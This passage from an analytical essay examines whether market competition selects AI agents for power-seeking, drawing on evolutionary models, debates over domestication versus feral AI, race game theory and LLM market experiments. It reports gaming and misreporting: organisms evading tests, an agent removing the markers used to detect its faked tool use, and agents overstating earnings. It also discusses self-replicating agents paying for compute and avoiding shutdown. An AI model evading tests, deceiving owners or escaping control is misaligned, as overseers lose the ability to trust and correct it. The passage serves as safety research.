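The effect of selection on hoarding depends heavily on the sign of *G*₁₂. If the training that makes agents competent also makes them careful about staying within their tasks, *G*₁₂ is negative, and selecting for earnings reduces hoarding. Correlated traits do occur in language models. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), a market that charged agents for the text they produced also selected for wrong answers to arithmetic problems. The researchers deliberately chose a well-known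 link, since models tend to calculate better when they write out their working, and they attribute it to the underlying model because it also appeared without selection. Other correlations may be harder to anticipate. If such links come from the model, developers can try to train models in which profit and power-seeking are not correlated, even if they cannot stop firms from selecting for profit.

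Breeders' methods work best when each generation differs only slightly from the one before. Harris argues that an advanced AI might design successors that have little in common with it, and a person can cause a similarly large change by rewriting an agent's whole prompt. Correlations measured in today's agents may then be of little use for predicting the next ones.

### Whether selection on conduct reaches values

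Owners and customers respond to what agents do, and agents with different values can do the same thing. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that markets favour firms that happen to behave profitably. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where travellers will still be driving, without knowing why they chose that road.

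If a market keeps only agents that sign exclusive contracts, we can infer little about their values. Some may want control, some may be following instructions and some may have miscalculated. Selection can't separate agents that behave alike in every situation the market presents, so a patient agent with good values could survive by copying the strategies of power-seeking agents, which is known as strategy-stealing. The differences in values would matter again if the market changed. An agent that signs exclusive contracts on instruction will stop when its owner tells it to, while one that wants control may not.

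Economists have since modelled values directly. In the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, players' preferences determine their actions, their actions determine their earnings, and their earnings determine which preferences spread. A preference can therefore spread even if it sometimes leads players to turn down money.

Suppose a supplier and a retailer's agent have 10 to divide. The supplier can offer the agent 5 or 1, and if the agent refuses, neither side gets anything. One kind of agent accepts any offer, while a proud one refuses an offer of 1. If suppliers can see which kind they are facing, they offer 5 to proud agents and 1 to the others, so pride spreads. If they can't see, their offer depends on how common pride is. Offering 5 leaves the supplier with 5 for certain, while offering 1 leaves it with 9, but only if the agent accepts.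 Suppliers therefore offer 1 as long as fewer than four-ninths of agents are proud. Proud agents then earn nothing, the others earn 1, and pride dies out.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied the general problem in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). In their model, randomly matched players always, sometimes or never see each other's preferences. If players always see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that the players do as well as they can together. If they never do, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, where neither player could earn more by changing only their own action.

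In a Prisoner's Dilemma, whether selection favors restraint can depend on whether agents can see each other's preferences. The payoffs here are those of the earlier arms race, with hoarding in place of arming. Each agent earns 4 if both hold back and 2 if both hoard. If only one hoards, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. When agents can't see each other's preferences, those that always hold back earn less than hoarders, whatever the mix of the two, because hoarding earns more against either kind. When preferences are visible, an agent can hold back with its own kind and hoard against hoarders. It then earns 4 from its own kind and 2 from hoarders, while hoarders earn 2 from everyone, so the conditionally restrained agents spread.

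Conditionally restrained agents don't need perfect information. Suppose each one recognises its partner's preferences only 10 per cent of the time and hoards whenever it is unsure. Two such agents then earn an average of 2.11 from each other, still more than 2. Dekel and colleagues similarly found that even a very small chance of seeing preferences can make some inefficient outcomes unstable.

That result depends on hoarders being unable to pass as restrained. Suppose conditionally restrained agents always recognise each other, but mistake hoarders for restrained agents in a fraction *e* of meetings. The restrained agents then increase their share of the population only if it already exceeds 2*e*/(2 − *e*). That threshold is about 11 per cent if hoarders pass as restrained one time in ten, and 67 per cent if they pass half the time. If they pass at least two-thirds of the time, restraint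 can't spread, whatever its initial share.

Trading partners usually see an agent's record but not its preferences. An agent that holds back in small deals and hoards in large ones could therefore pass as restrained for years. Its partners might discover the difference only when a contract was large enough for the agent to sacrifice its reputation.

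## The dispute over who controls the reproduction of AI systems

Hendrycks expects competition to make AI agents selfish because AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that dog breeding meets the same conditions and has often produced meek, obedient animals. The same equations describe selection by hard winters and by dog breeders, but the resulting animals are very different. If Boudry and Friederich are right, the effect of competition on AI agents depends largely on who decides which agents to copy.

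### Domestication and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). A population is more Darwinian if, for example, offspring closely resemble their parents, small changes in a trait change fitness only slightly, and success depends more on an individual's own characteristics than on luck. Empires are a marginal case because they grow and shrink without clearly reproducing.

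AI development also looks marginal by these standards. Engineers redesign systems in large leaps, and companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so lines of descent become tangled. Boudry and Friederich think this weakens selection. But bacteria also pass resistance genes between unrelated lineages, which speeds up their evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how a language model might do something similar by predicting which abilities it needed to survive and then finding code that provided them.

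Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference from biological evolution is that people with some foresight choose which AI systems to build, release and withdraw. They accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. They say he uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that AI systems evolve, but his conclusion about selfishness holds only for blind selection, which nobody directs with foresight. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether evolution occurs, but think it greatly affects which traits evolve. People killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, so meekness made dogs fitter in many breeds. Breeders who wanted vicious fighting dogs produced them through the same process.

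This is a good objection to inferring selfishness from Lewontin's conditions alone. But Hendrycks also argues that competition will weaken people's control over which agents spread, and the example of dogs doesn't address that. Boudry and Friederich therefore turn to two industries where one might expect competition to erode safety. Airlines compete hard for passengers, yet flying has become much safer. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than most other sources, even counting its accidents, although critics once predicted that operators would neglect safety to produce cheaper electricity.

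Boudry and Friederich add that competition has this effect only if customers, regulators and courts reward safety. Given that condition, their examples support part of the structural claim, because the environment strongly influenced how safe aircraft and reactors became. That environment happened to reward caution, which counts against the idea that competition always favours power-seeking but doesn't show that a developer could rely on good training in a market that rewarded something else. Plane crashes are also hard to hide, whereas regulators may never hear of an exclusive contract that leaves a rival short of stock.

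Boudry and Friederich also accept that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear power. Reactor inspectors can concentrate on known failures such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI could fail in countless ways that its engineers don't understand. They compare this to traditional plant breeding, where a dormant gene could reactivate and make a new potato variety poisonous, but they think the breeders' ignorance didn't make the selection blind.

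Yet breeders have produced a poisonous potato unintentionally. Darwin described a process between deliberate breeding and natural selection, which he called unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. A retailer that copies its highest-earning AI purchasing agent may select for hoarding in the same way.

Boudry and Friederich accept that a domesticated system can be dangerous, since a weapon that an army had selected for lethality would be fully domesticated. They describe AI systems that copy themselves without supervision as feral. Like Hendrycks, they expect that many generations of competition for computing time and money would lead feral systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off.

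### Breeders, ecosystems and programs that played dead

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026. In their breeder scenarios, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In their ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. According to the abstract, selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to "cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even in very simple systems.

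Part of their evidence comes from digital evolution, in which small computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors. The best-known example is Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that the only selective pressure in Tierra was for rapid copying, so the programs became shorter. Some began running the copying code of other programs instead of their own. Ray's original program had 80 instructions, while one of these parasites had 45. Tierra shows how easily blind selection can produce exploitation, but it provides little evidence about systems whose reproduction people control.

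A more relevant case comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand accounts by researchers whose programs had surprised them. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. The organisms could copy themselves faster by performing certain computing tasks, and Ofria wanted to exclude this effect from his results. He had the system pause at every mutation, test the mutant in an isolated environment, and delete it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stopped rising at first, but later climbed rapidly.

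Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying themselves, so they looked harmless in the test and then copied faster in the main population. He changed the test to use inputs as random as those outside it. The organisms then evolved to perform the helpful tasks only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and it could still use them to copy faster afterwards. Ofria finally stopped the evasion by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that exceeded its ancestors' rate.

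Ofria could delete any organism, but the organisms copied themselves, so his experiment was partly a breeder scenario and partly an ecosystem. It shows that a test can select for the ability to pass it, even among programs far too simple to understand that anyone is testing them.

### What breeders can see

Boudry replied to Müller and colleagues in PNAS in July 2026 with a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry's longer version of the argument, discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues had presented as a step towards an ecosystem. This system keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model rewrite it and tests the result. Boudry points out that humans chose the tests, which involve fixing software bugs and solving programming problems, and concludes that the agents remain domesticated.

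Boudry is right about who controls the copying, but that control did not always produce the intended trait. Jenny Zhang and colleagues, who built the system, also tried to use it to stop agents from pretending to have used software tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect this.

Müller and colleagues also objected that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and even if its developer selects for docility, later users may select for engagement or for the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that most domestication also happened without central control. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices, and their varied tastes produced varied breeds, so many independent selectors should make it less likely that AI systems all converge on selfishness. This is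 plausible where the selectors want different things, but six competing retailers all want profit and could converge on the same hoarding agent without coordinating.

Boudry also says that harm from agents bred for engagement or attack comes from human intentions rather than blind evolution, as with cigarettes designed to be addictive. This distinction matters more to whether the process should be called Darwinian than to the structural claim, which would still be true if competition led people to choose power-seeking agents deliberately.

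The two sides also disagree about whether selecting AI for intelligence weakens human control. Müller and colleagues argue that breeders could safely select cows for milk or dogs for their coats because those traits did not affect the breeders' control of the animals. Selecting AI for cognitive ability, they say, closes the gap in intelligence that makes control possible. Boudry replies that chess computers have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, however good it becomes, while an agent with a budget and access to other computers can use its intelligence to influence the people who supervise it.

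In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that breeders of complex AI will probably have to judge it by its outward behaviour, as Müller and colleagues argued in their published reply, and that this carries some risk. He adds that breeders selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing the genetics behind the traits they liked.

Dog breeders lived with their animals for years and saw them in the conditions in which they would work. Testers of AI agents often lack this advantage. They may see an agent for a few hours in conditions that differ from its later work, much as Ofria's first test differed from life in the main population. If they miss a flaw, thousands of copies of the agent may share it, rather than a single animal.

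Control over copying is therefore not enough if the selectors can't observe the trait they care about. In the model by Harris, deception spreads even though humans decide which AIs to run. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, reach a similar conclusion about agents that direct their own evolution by generating variants of themselves and keeping the best. Their model supposes that individuals choose between two actions and that the environment rewards the first with probability *p*. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if a fraction *p* of its members take the first action. If a fraction *f* do so instead, the expected loss of growth per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is:

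*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

Suppose the right fraction is 80 per cent, but the agents evaluate their variants against a target of 60 per cent. Once they reach 60 per cent, the loss is about 0.09, so the lineage typically multiplies by about 9 per cent less in each generation than it could. Generating more variants only brings it to the wrong target sooner. Lo and Zhao find that natural selection on actual results can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. In a market, however, those results are profits, so selection would not correct an agent that hoarded profitably.

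Ofria's eventual solution suggests that following a lineage after release is a better form of control than relying on one test beforehand. Rana and Singh propose something similar for high-impact agents. Developers would keep records of descent covering each agent's prompts, memory, tools and model modifications, and every variant would carry a revocable digital signature. This would help only if the records included the behaviour that matters. For example, nobody could detect hoarding from a complete history of a purchasing agent's prompts without also comparing its orders with its store's sales.

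### Whether concealment presupposes selfishness

Boudry and Friederich consider the possibility that an intelligent agent works out what its selectors want and hides its selfishness from them. They agree that a selfish agent would do this, but say the argument is close to circular because it assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. For the process to be Darwinian, agents would have to become gradually more selfish and deceptive over many generations without developers managing to stop them. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

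The charge of circularity applies to an argument that assumes a scheming agent from the start. But Ofria's organisms had no motives to hide, and they still concealed their copying rates. This required only heritable variation in how they behaved inside and outside the test, and some advantage in use for the trait the test was meant to remove. A purchasing agent that hoarded only in large deals would meet these conditions if its tests included only small ones.

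Selfishness could also come from training, in which case selection would only have to preserve it. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside as not Darwinian, though they admit that the distinction would be small consolation after a catastrophe. These cases make it harder to claim that competition selects for power-seeking regardless of training. If agents seek power because of how developers trained them, and competition merely fails to remove the trait, different training might have prevented the problem.

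In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry also argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it does. By contrast, a moth with deceptive wing markings has no idea what it is doing, but the deception serves an interest because the genes behind it become more common when it works. Boudry regards the lies that language models tell in experiments as the appearance of deception. He says the models produce them because they learned from human writing and continue whatever story the experimenter has set up.

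This may be true of a chatbot that is never judged on its answers, but it isn't true of an agent whose owner relies on its reports when deciding whether to keep it. If one agent overstates its earnings and the owner believes it, other retailers may copy that agent and drop an honest one. Boudry says that deception lowers fitness because AI companies retrain models that deceive. That is true when the companies notice the deception, but deception they miss could raise fitness.

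Boudry takes some of this argument from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology. Drexler argues in *The Resource Frame* (2026) that evolution selected whole organisms, which had to stay alive to reproduce, so all their capacities developed to serve survival. AI developers, by contrast, select parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, designs that learn efficiently and training procedures that work reliably. None of this rewards a particular system for persisting. Many products now combine dozens of models that start up for one task and then stop, so there may not even be a particular system to reward.

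This is a good reason not to expect training alone to produce a survival drive. But after release, customers keep or drop whole products, even if no part of them runs continuously. Selection could still favour the systems Hendrycks worries about, which are so embedded in a company's work that they are hard to switch off.

Drexler thinks people select AI systems for pleasing them, which could damage human judgment in the way that social media designed for engagement has encouraged addiction and polarisation. He also accepts that language models can learn to imitate people who seek power, and that some uses could produce goal-directed agents. His central claim is that capable systems can remain under human direction, and he needs only some workable designs to support it. Such designs would refute the strongest version of the structural claim if they still worked under competition, but they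 wouldn't refute the weaker versions if customers usually preferred something else.

### Agents that copy and pay for themselves

Everyone in this dispute thinks selection among agents beyond human control would be dangerous. A press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, absolute and complete. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and expects some to escape eventually, through accident or malice.

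To become independent, an agent would first need a model's weights to copy. An agent that runs on a company's hosted model could copy its prompt and open another account, but the company could close both accounts. If the weights are public or the agent has stolen them, it could run them on any sufficiently powerful computer, but it would have to buy or steal computing time and avoid shutdown long enough to make another copy.

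Suppose each copy earns £600 a month, costs £500 a month to run and needs £1,000 to launch another. Every ten copies can then fund one new copy a month. If investigators shut down 5 per cent of the copies each month, the population grows by about 4.5 per cent a month and doubles in about 16 months. If they shut down 10 per cent, it slowly shrinks. It also shrinks if they shut down only 5 per cent but running costs rise to £550.

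Competition could hold back independent copies of an AI model. A legitimate business could run the same model without hiding it, and could lower its prices until the copies no longer covered their costs. The copies would do best at work that honest rivals avoid, such as fraud, or on hijacked computers. Copies on hijacked computers would need little income, so their growth would depend on whether they could break into new machines faster than defenders found them.

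Researchers have demonstrated some of the steps needed for AI systems to reproduce on their own. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and a 2026 experiment in which language models exploited weaknesses in other computers to copy themselves without authorisation. They cite no agent that earned enough to pay for its own computing. They don't attribute either result to evolution, although they think such abilities could lead to an ecosystem.

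Self-copying alone would not be enough for natural selection, which also requires variation. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses replicate without any source of it. Rana and Singh propose that assessors check for the ingredients of evolution, and also for whether a system can create new instances of itself and act on the outside world through browsers, cloud services or robots.

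Rana and Singh would also prohibit agents from acquiring cloud computing autonomously or deploying themselves without supervision. Those two rules would be the most useful against selection for power-seeking, because an agent that could rent its own computers would no longer need the firm's approval to keep running. A firm that only rewrites prompts, even every night, can still decide which agents run.

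If independent agents started to vary and spread, selection would act directly on their ability to earn money, gain access and avoid shutdown. They might not need the millions of generations that wild organisms had to adapt, because they could redesign themselves. Boudry and Friederich argue that agents able to do this would direct their own evolution, so blind selection might never take over. But agents with different plans could still compete for the same computers, and those that planned to acquire more computers would tend to become more common.

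Attempts to remove such agents could also make them more resistant. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect containment to the overuse of antibiotics, which kills vulnerable bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply. Boudry accepts this but expects a long arms race, not a catastrophe. Defenders have fought computer viruses for decades without losing control of the world's computers, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. They are more likely to do so when the hosts have never been exposed to them. For example, a fungus that people spread around the world has driven dozens of amphibian species to extinction.

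## Game theory of competing developers and operators

As long as people decide which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw, the effect of competition between those systems depends on what people choose, and these people are also competing with each other. Developers choose how much care to take before releasing a model, and operators, the firms that run agents, choose how much authority to give the agents. Competition can push everyone in either group towards a choice that none of them would have made without competitors.

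### Developers who trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race among *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. When μ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The enmity *e* is 0 if teams don't mind who wins, and 1 if they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

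Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. They all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But if it was going to win anyway, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/*n* on average. The gain and the cost balance when

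*s* = μ/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams reduces safety because each team is then less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own lack of precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With *e* at 1 and μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
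|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Information is dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks, and a leader that sees a close rival will cut its precautions to stay in front. Adding teams usually increases the risk too, but if teams know only their own capability and μ is 8, going from two teams to five lowers it from 2.1 to 1.6 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five is rarely weak.

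The risk of disaster also depends on the teams' motives. Halving the enmity among five uninformed teams cuts it from 60 to 20 per cent. The disasters in this model are accidents and needn't involve power-seeking, but a developer that skimps on testing would presumably also miss more power-seeking systems. Racing could therefore lower the share of power-seekers that developers remove in each generation, which helps determine whether selection for power-seeking outweighs training against it.

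The result about information depends on each team choosing only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of what is safe, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the leader stops at some point and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in this model, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. AI companies release new models every few months and watch each other closely, so this model is probably the better guide to whether openness helps.

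*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to model a race between three labs. When racing, the labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 4 per cent. The 75 per cent is an assumption borrowed from a published scenario, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the real world. The incentives that produce the gap are more general. Each lab bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, and each gains commercially by arriving first.

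If one lab in Gan's model slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. This is a problem for people who are counting on voluntary restraint. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes one of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety standards exist. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies went further and asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September, six companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it sets no limit on speed, and Gan expects that it won't slow the race.

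### When a moratorium is in a state's interest

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often say that each state does better to keep racing, whatever its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is true only if governments think losing control of AI would be mild enough compared with losing the race.

In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. *C* is the harm to both states from losing control of AI. σ measures uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and a higher σ makes racing less likely to decide the outcome.

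Let *s* be the safety level of a racing state, 0.85, and let *B* be (1 − *s*)/σ. *L* is a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state should pause too when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − exp(−*B*))*L*/(1 − *s*) − 1

If its rival races, the state should still pause when

*C* ≥ *sW*(exp(*B*) − 1)*L*/(1 − *s*) − 1

For two evenly matched states, *L* is 1/2, and the thresholds are:

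| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause without needing to trust each other. In between, each pauses only if it expects the other to, much as in the security dilemma.

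A lead can make a moratorium harder to reach. If *C* is 2 and *W* and σ are as in the first row, evenly matched states would be willing to pause together. But if one state is ahead by 0.2 and racing is worth only 0.15, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard races to catch up. People seem to behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

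Roussel and colleagues treat pausing as completely safe and assign no penalty to the delay, which favours a moratorium. They also treat each state as a single actor that chooses once. Their model still shows that racing isn't always the self-interested choice. They think governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, citing opinion polls and the new national AI safety institutes, though they accept that competition still dominates. But a government could share that fear and still race if it didn't trust its rival to stop.

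### Making restraint believable

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't threaten their survival even if AI gave it overwhelming power. The paper's aim is to prevent a pre-emptive war, but a believable promise might also make a moratorium easier, because *W* would fall if losing the race became less frightening. In the table above, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 halves the *C* at which evenly matched states would pause together.

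Such promises are hard to believe because penalties that look large today might seem trivial to a country that had gained so much power. The country's intentions could also change once it had that power, which is close to Copeland's worry about friendly states.

Suppose that dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive government. If a government spends 30 now to look peaceful, that is weak evidence of its intentions, because an aggressive one would also spend 30 to avoid being attacked and gain 100 later. A penalty of 30 for breaking a promise of peace would not deter it either, since it would still come out 70 ahead. The penalty would have to be at least 100, and damage to its reputation is unlikely to be enough, because a dominant country has less to fear from what others think.

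Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The United States could also build AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries, but rivals would have to verify both that the known systems would refuse and that there were no secret ones. Patell and Guest think restraint is hardest to demonstrate if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. If this is uncertain, which is more realistic, a promise might only need to make waiting look better than war.

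### How agents can gain power that none of them sought

Operators can get into a similar race over how much they let their agents do. Suppose each of the six retailers earns £100,000 a quarter and has a manager approve every contract its purchasing agent negotiates. One retailer then lets its agent sign contracts without approval. That agent reaches the best deals first, so its retailer gains £10,000 a quarter from each rival that still requires approval.

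| Retailers whose agents sign alone | Profit of each of these | Profit of each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | £100,000 |
| 1 | £150,000 | £90,000 |
| 3 | £130,000 | £70,000 |
| 5 | £110,000 | £50,000 |
| 6 | £100,000 | – |

Whatever its rivals do, a retailer earns £50,000 more by letting its agent sign alone, so all six end up doing it. They then earn the same as they did at the start, but the agents now control all the purchasing. If only one retailer brought back approval, its profit would fall to £50,000.

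None of the agents sought this authority, and using it isn't power-seeking, because signing contracts has become part of their task.

A manager who signs every contract may still have little control. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the economists' distinction between formal and real authority to argue that a system can gain real authority by choosing which options managers see. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a way to check for this when AI companies let agents help direct research. A company would plant flawed proposals among those the agents submit and count how many the human reviewers reject.

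Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of whole societies in this way, even without coordinated power-seeking by AI. People influence economies and governments through their votes and purchases, but also because both depend on their work. Around 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour. If AI did most of that work, people would have less money to spend, and firms would have less reason to make what they want. If governments could tax AI profits instead of citizens, they might also become less responsive to the public, as some oil-funded governments have. Firms could use the profits from replacing people to lobby against any limits on doing so.

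Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such limits would last. The more a rule reduces profits, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that adopt strict rules may fall behind those that don't.

Delegation by owners is a different process from selection for power-seeking, which requires agents that differ. The six retailers' agents could all be identical and never change, because their owners change what they are allowed to do. Training an agent never to exceed its task is a good safeguard against selection for power-seeking, but it also makes owners more willing to give the agent authority. Delegation can therefore happen almost regardless of the agents' values, as long as they are reliable enough. The two processes could still reinforce each other, since an agent that signs its own contracts has more chances to hoard resources than one whose manager reads them first.

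Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include feedback that speeds up the loss of control but leave out feedback that would slow it. People who are losing control are likely to notice, organise and resist. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the process is inevitable. In the retail example, though, all six owners could see what was happening and still not want to be the first to reverse it. To work, resistance would have to make delegation less profitable or bind all six owners at once.

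Liability can make delegation less profitable, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists it among the reasons why competition need not reduce safety. Suppose an agent that signs alone has a 6 per cent chance each quarter of doing £1 million of damage to other people, and that a manager's approval would prevent it. If the retailer has to pay for the damage, delegation costs it an average of £60,000 a quarter and gains it only £50,000, so it keeps the manager. But a retailer with only £500,000 can't pay more than that, so its expected cost is £30,000 and it delegates anyway. Compulsory insurance would solve this problem if insurers charged for the full risk. It wouldn't help much if victims could prove only half the time which agent had harmed them, because the expected cost would again be £30,000.

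Customers could also reverse the incentive, as passengers helped to do for airlines. Suppose distrust moves £12,000 a quarter from each retailer whose agent signs alone to each retailer that keeps a manager in charge, while faster deals move £10,000 the other way. Even if none of its five rivals restored approval, a retailer that did would gain a net £2,000 from each of them, or £10,000 in total. But shoppers rarely know how a shop buys its toasters, so they would need some way to tell the retailers apart, such as an independently audited label.

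## Experiments in which competition changes the agents

Evolutionary and game-theoretic models show what competition would do to agents that vary in some assumed way, but they can't show how language models actually vary, or whether trained values last once someone copies or retrains the winners. Researchers have been testing these questions on language models since 2024, though they have mostly measured errors, greed and deception, which are easier to score than power-seeking.

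### Selection on prompts alone

The simplest of these experiments is the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, spent 25 rounds on arithmetic problems such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). They differed only in their system prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid nothing for mistakes but 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt Claude had rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable agents. Claude was told to vary the text but given no hint of what to aim for.

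In both markets, the average agent started out making a loss. An agent facing fines had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even, and the agents started at 37 per cent. An agent paying for tokens broke even if it used 100 per answer. The average at the start was 309, and an agent that kept using that many would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth. The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition.

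| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the neutral condition, agents neither earned nor paid anything. Each round, rewritten copies of random agents replaced two other random agents, so this condition shows the effect of rewriting without selection. The rise in accuracy to 67 per cent could be chance, since there were only ten runs. If it wasn't chance, then Claude tends to write more careful prompts than the one it started from, which may explain part of the improvement in the market with fines. The fall to 10 per cent is stronger evidence of selection, because any such tendency would have raised accuracy.

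Charging for tokens also made agents less accurate, because models calculate better when they write out their working. The correlation between an agent's token use and its accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral condition. Late prompts in the market that charged for tokens included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent.

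The agents could not have been strategising, because the researchers never told them how payment worked in the market or that they could go bankrupt, and gave them no feedback or memory. The copy of Claude that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either. Claude's training didn't prevent the collapse. Every agent submitted an answer in every round, even when its prompt discouraged it from working one out. A firm could get the same result by repeatedly switching to the cheapest prompt if nobody checked the answers.

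Pilgrim and colleagues used only one model, so they couldn't test whether a model with different values would have resisted the competitive pressure. Their agents also never interacted with each other, and a wrong answer gave an agent no power over anyone.

### Selection among different models

An earlier experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), did compare models. It had groups of twelve agents play a donation game. In each round, one agent in each pair could give up some of its resources, and the other received twice that amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone donates, but an agent does better in the short run by keeping its resources. Donors could see how their partner had treated someone else in the previous round. After twelve rounds, the richest half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their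 own.

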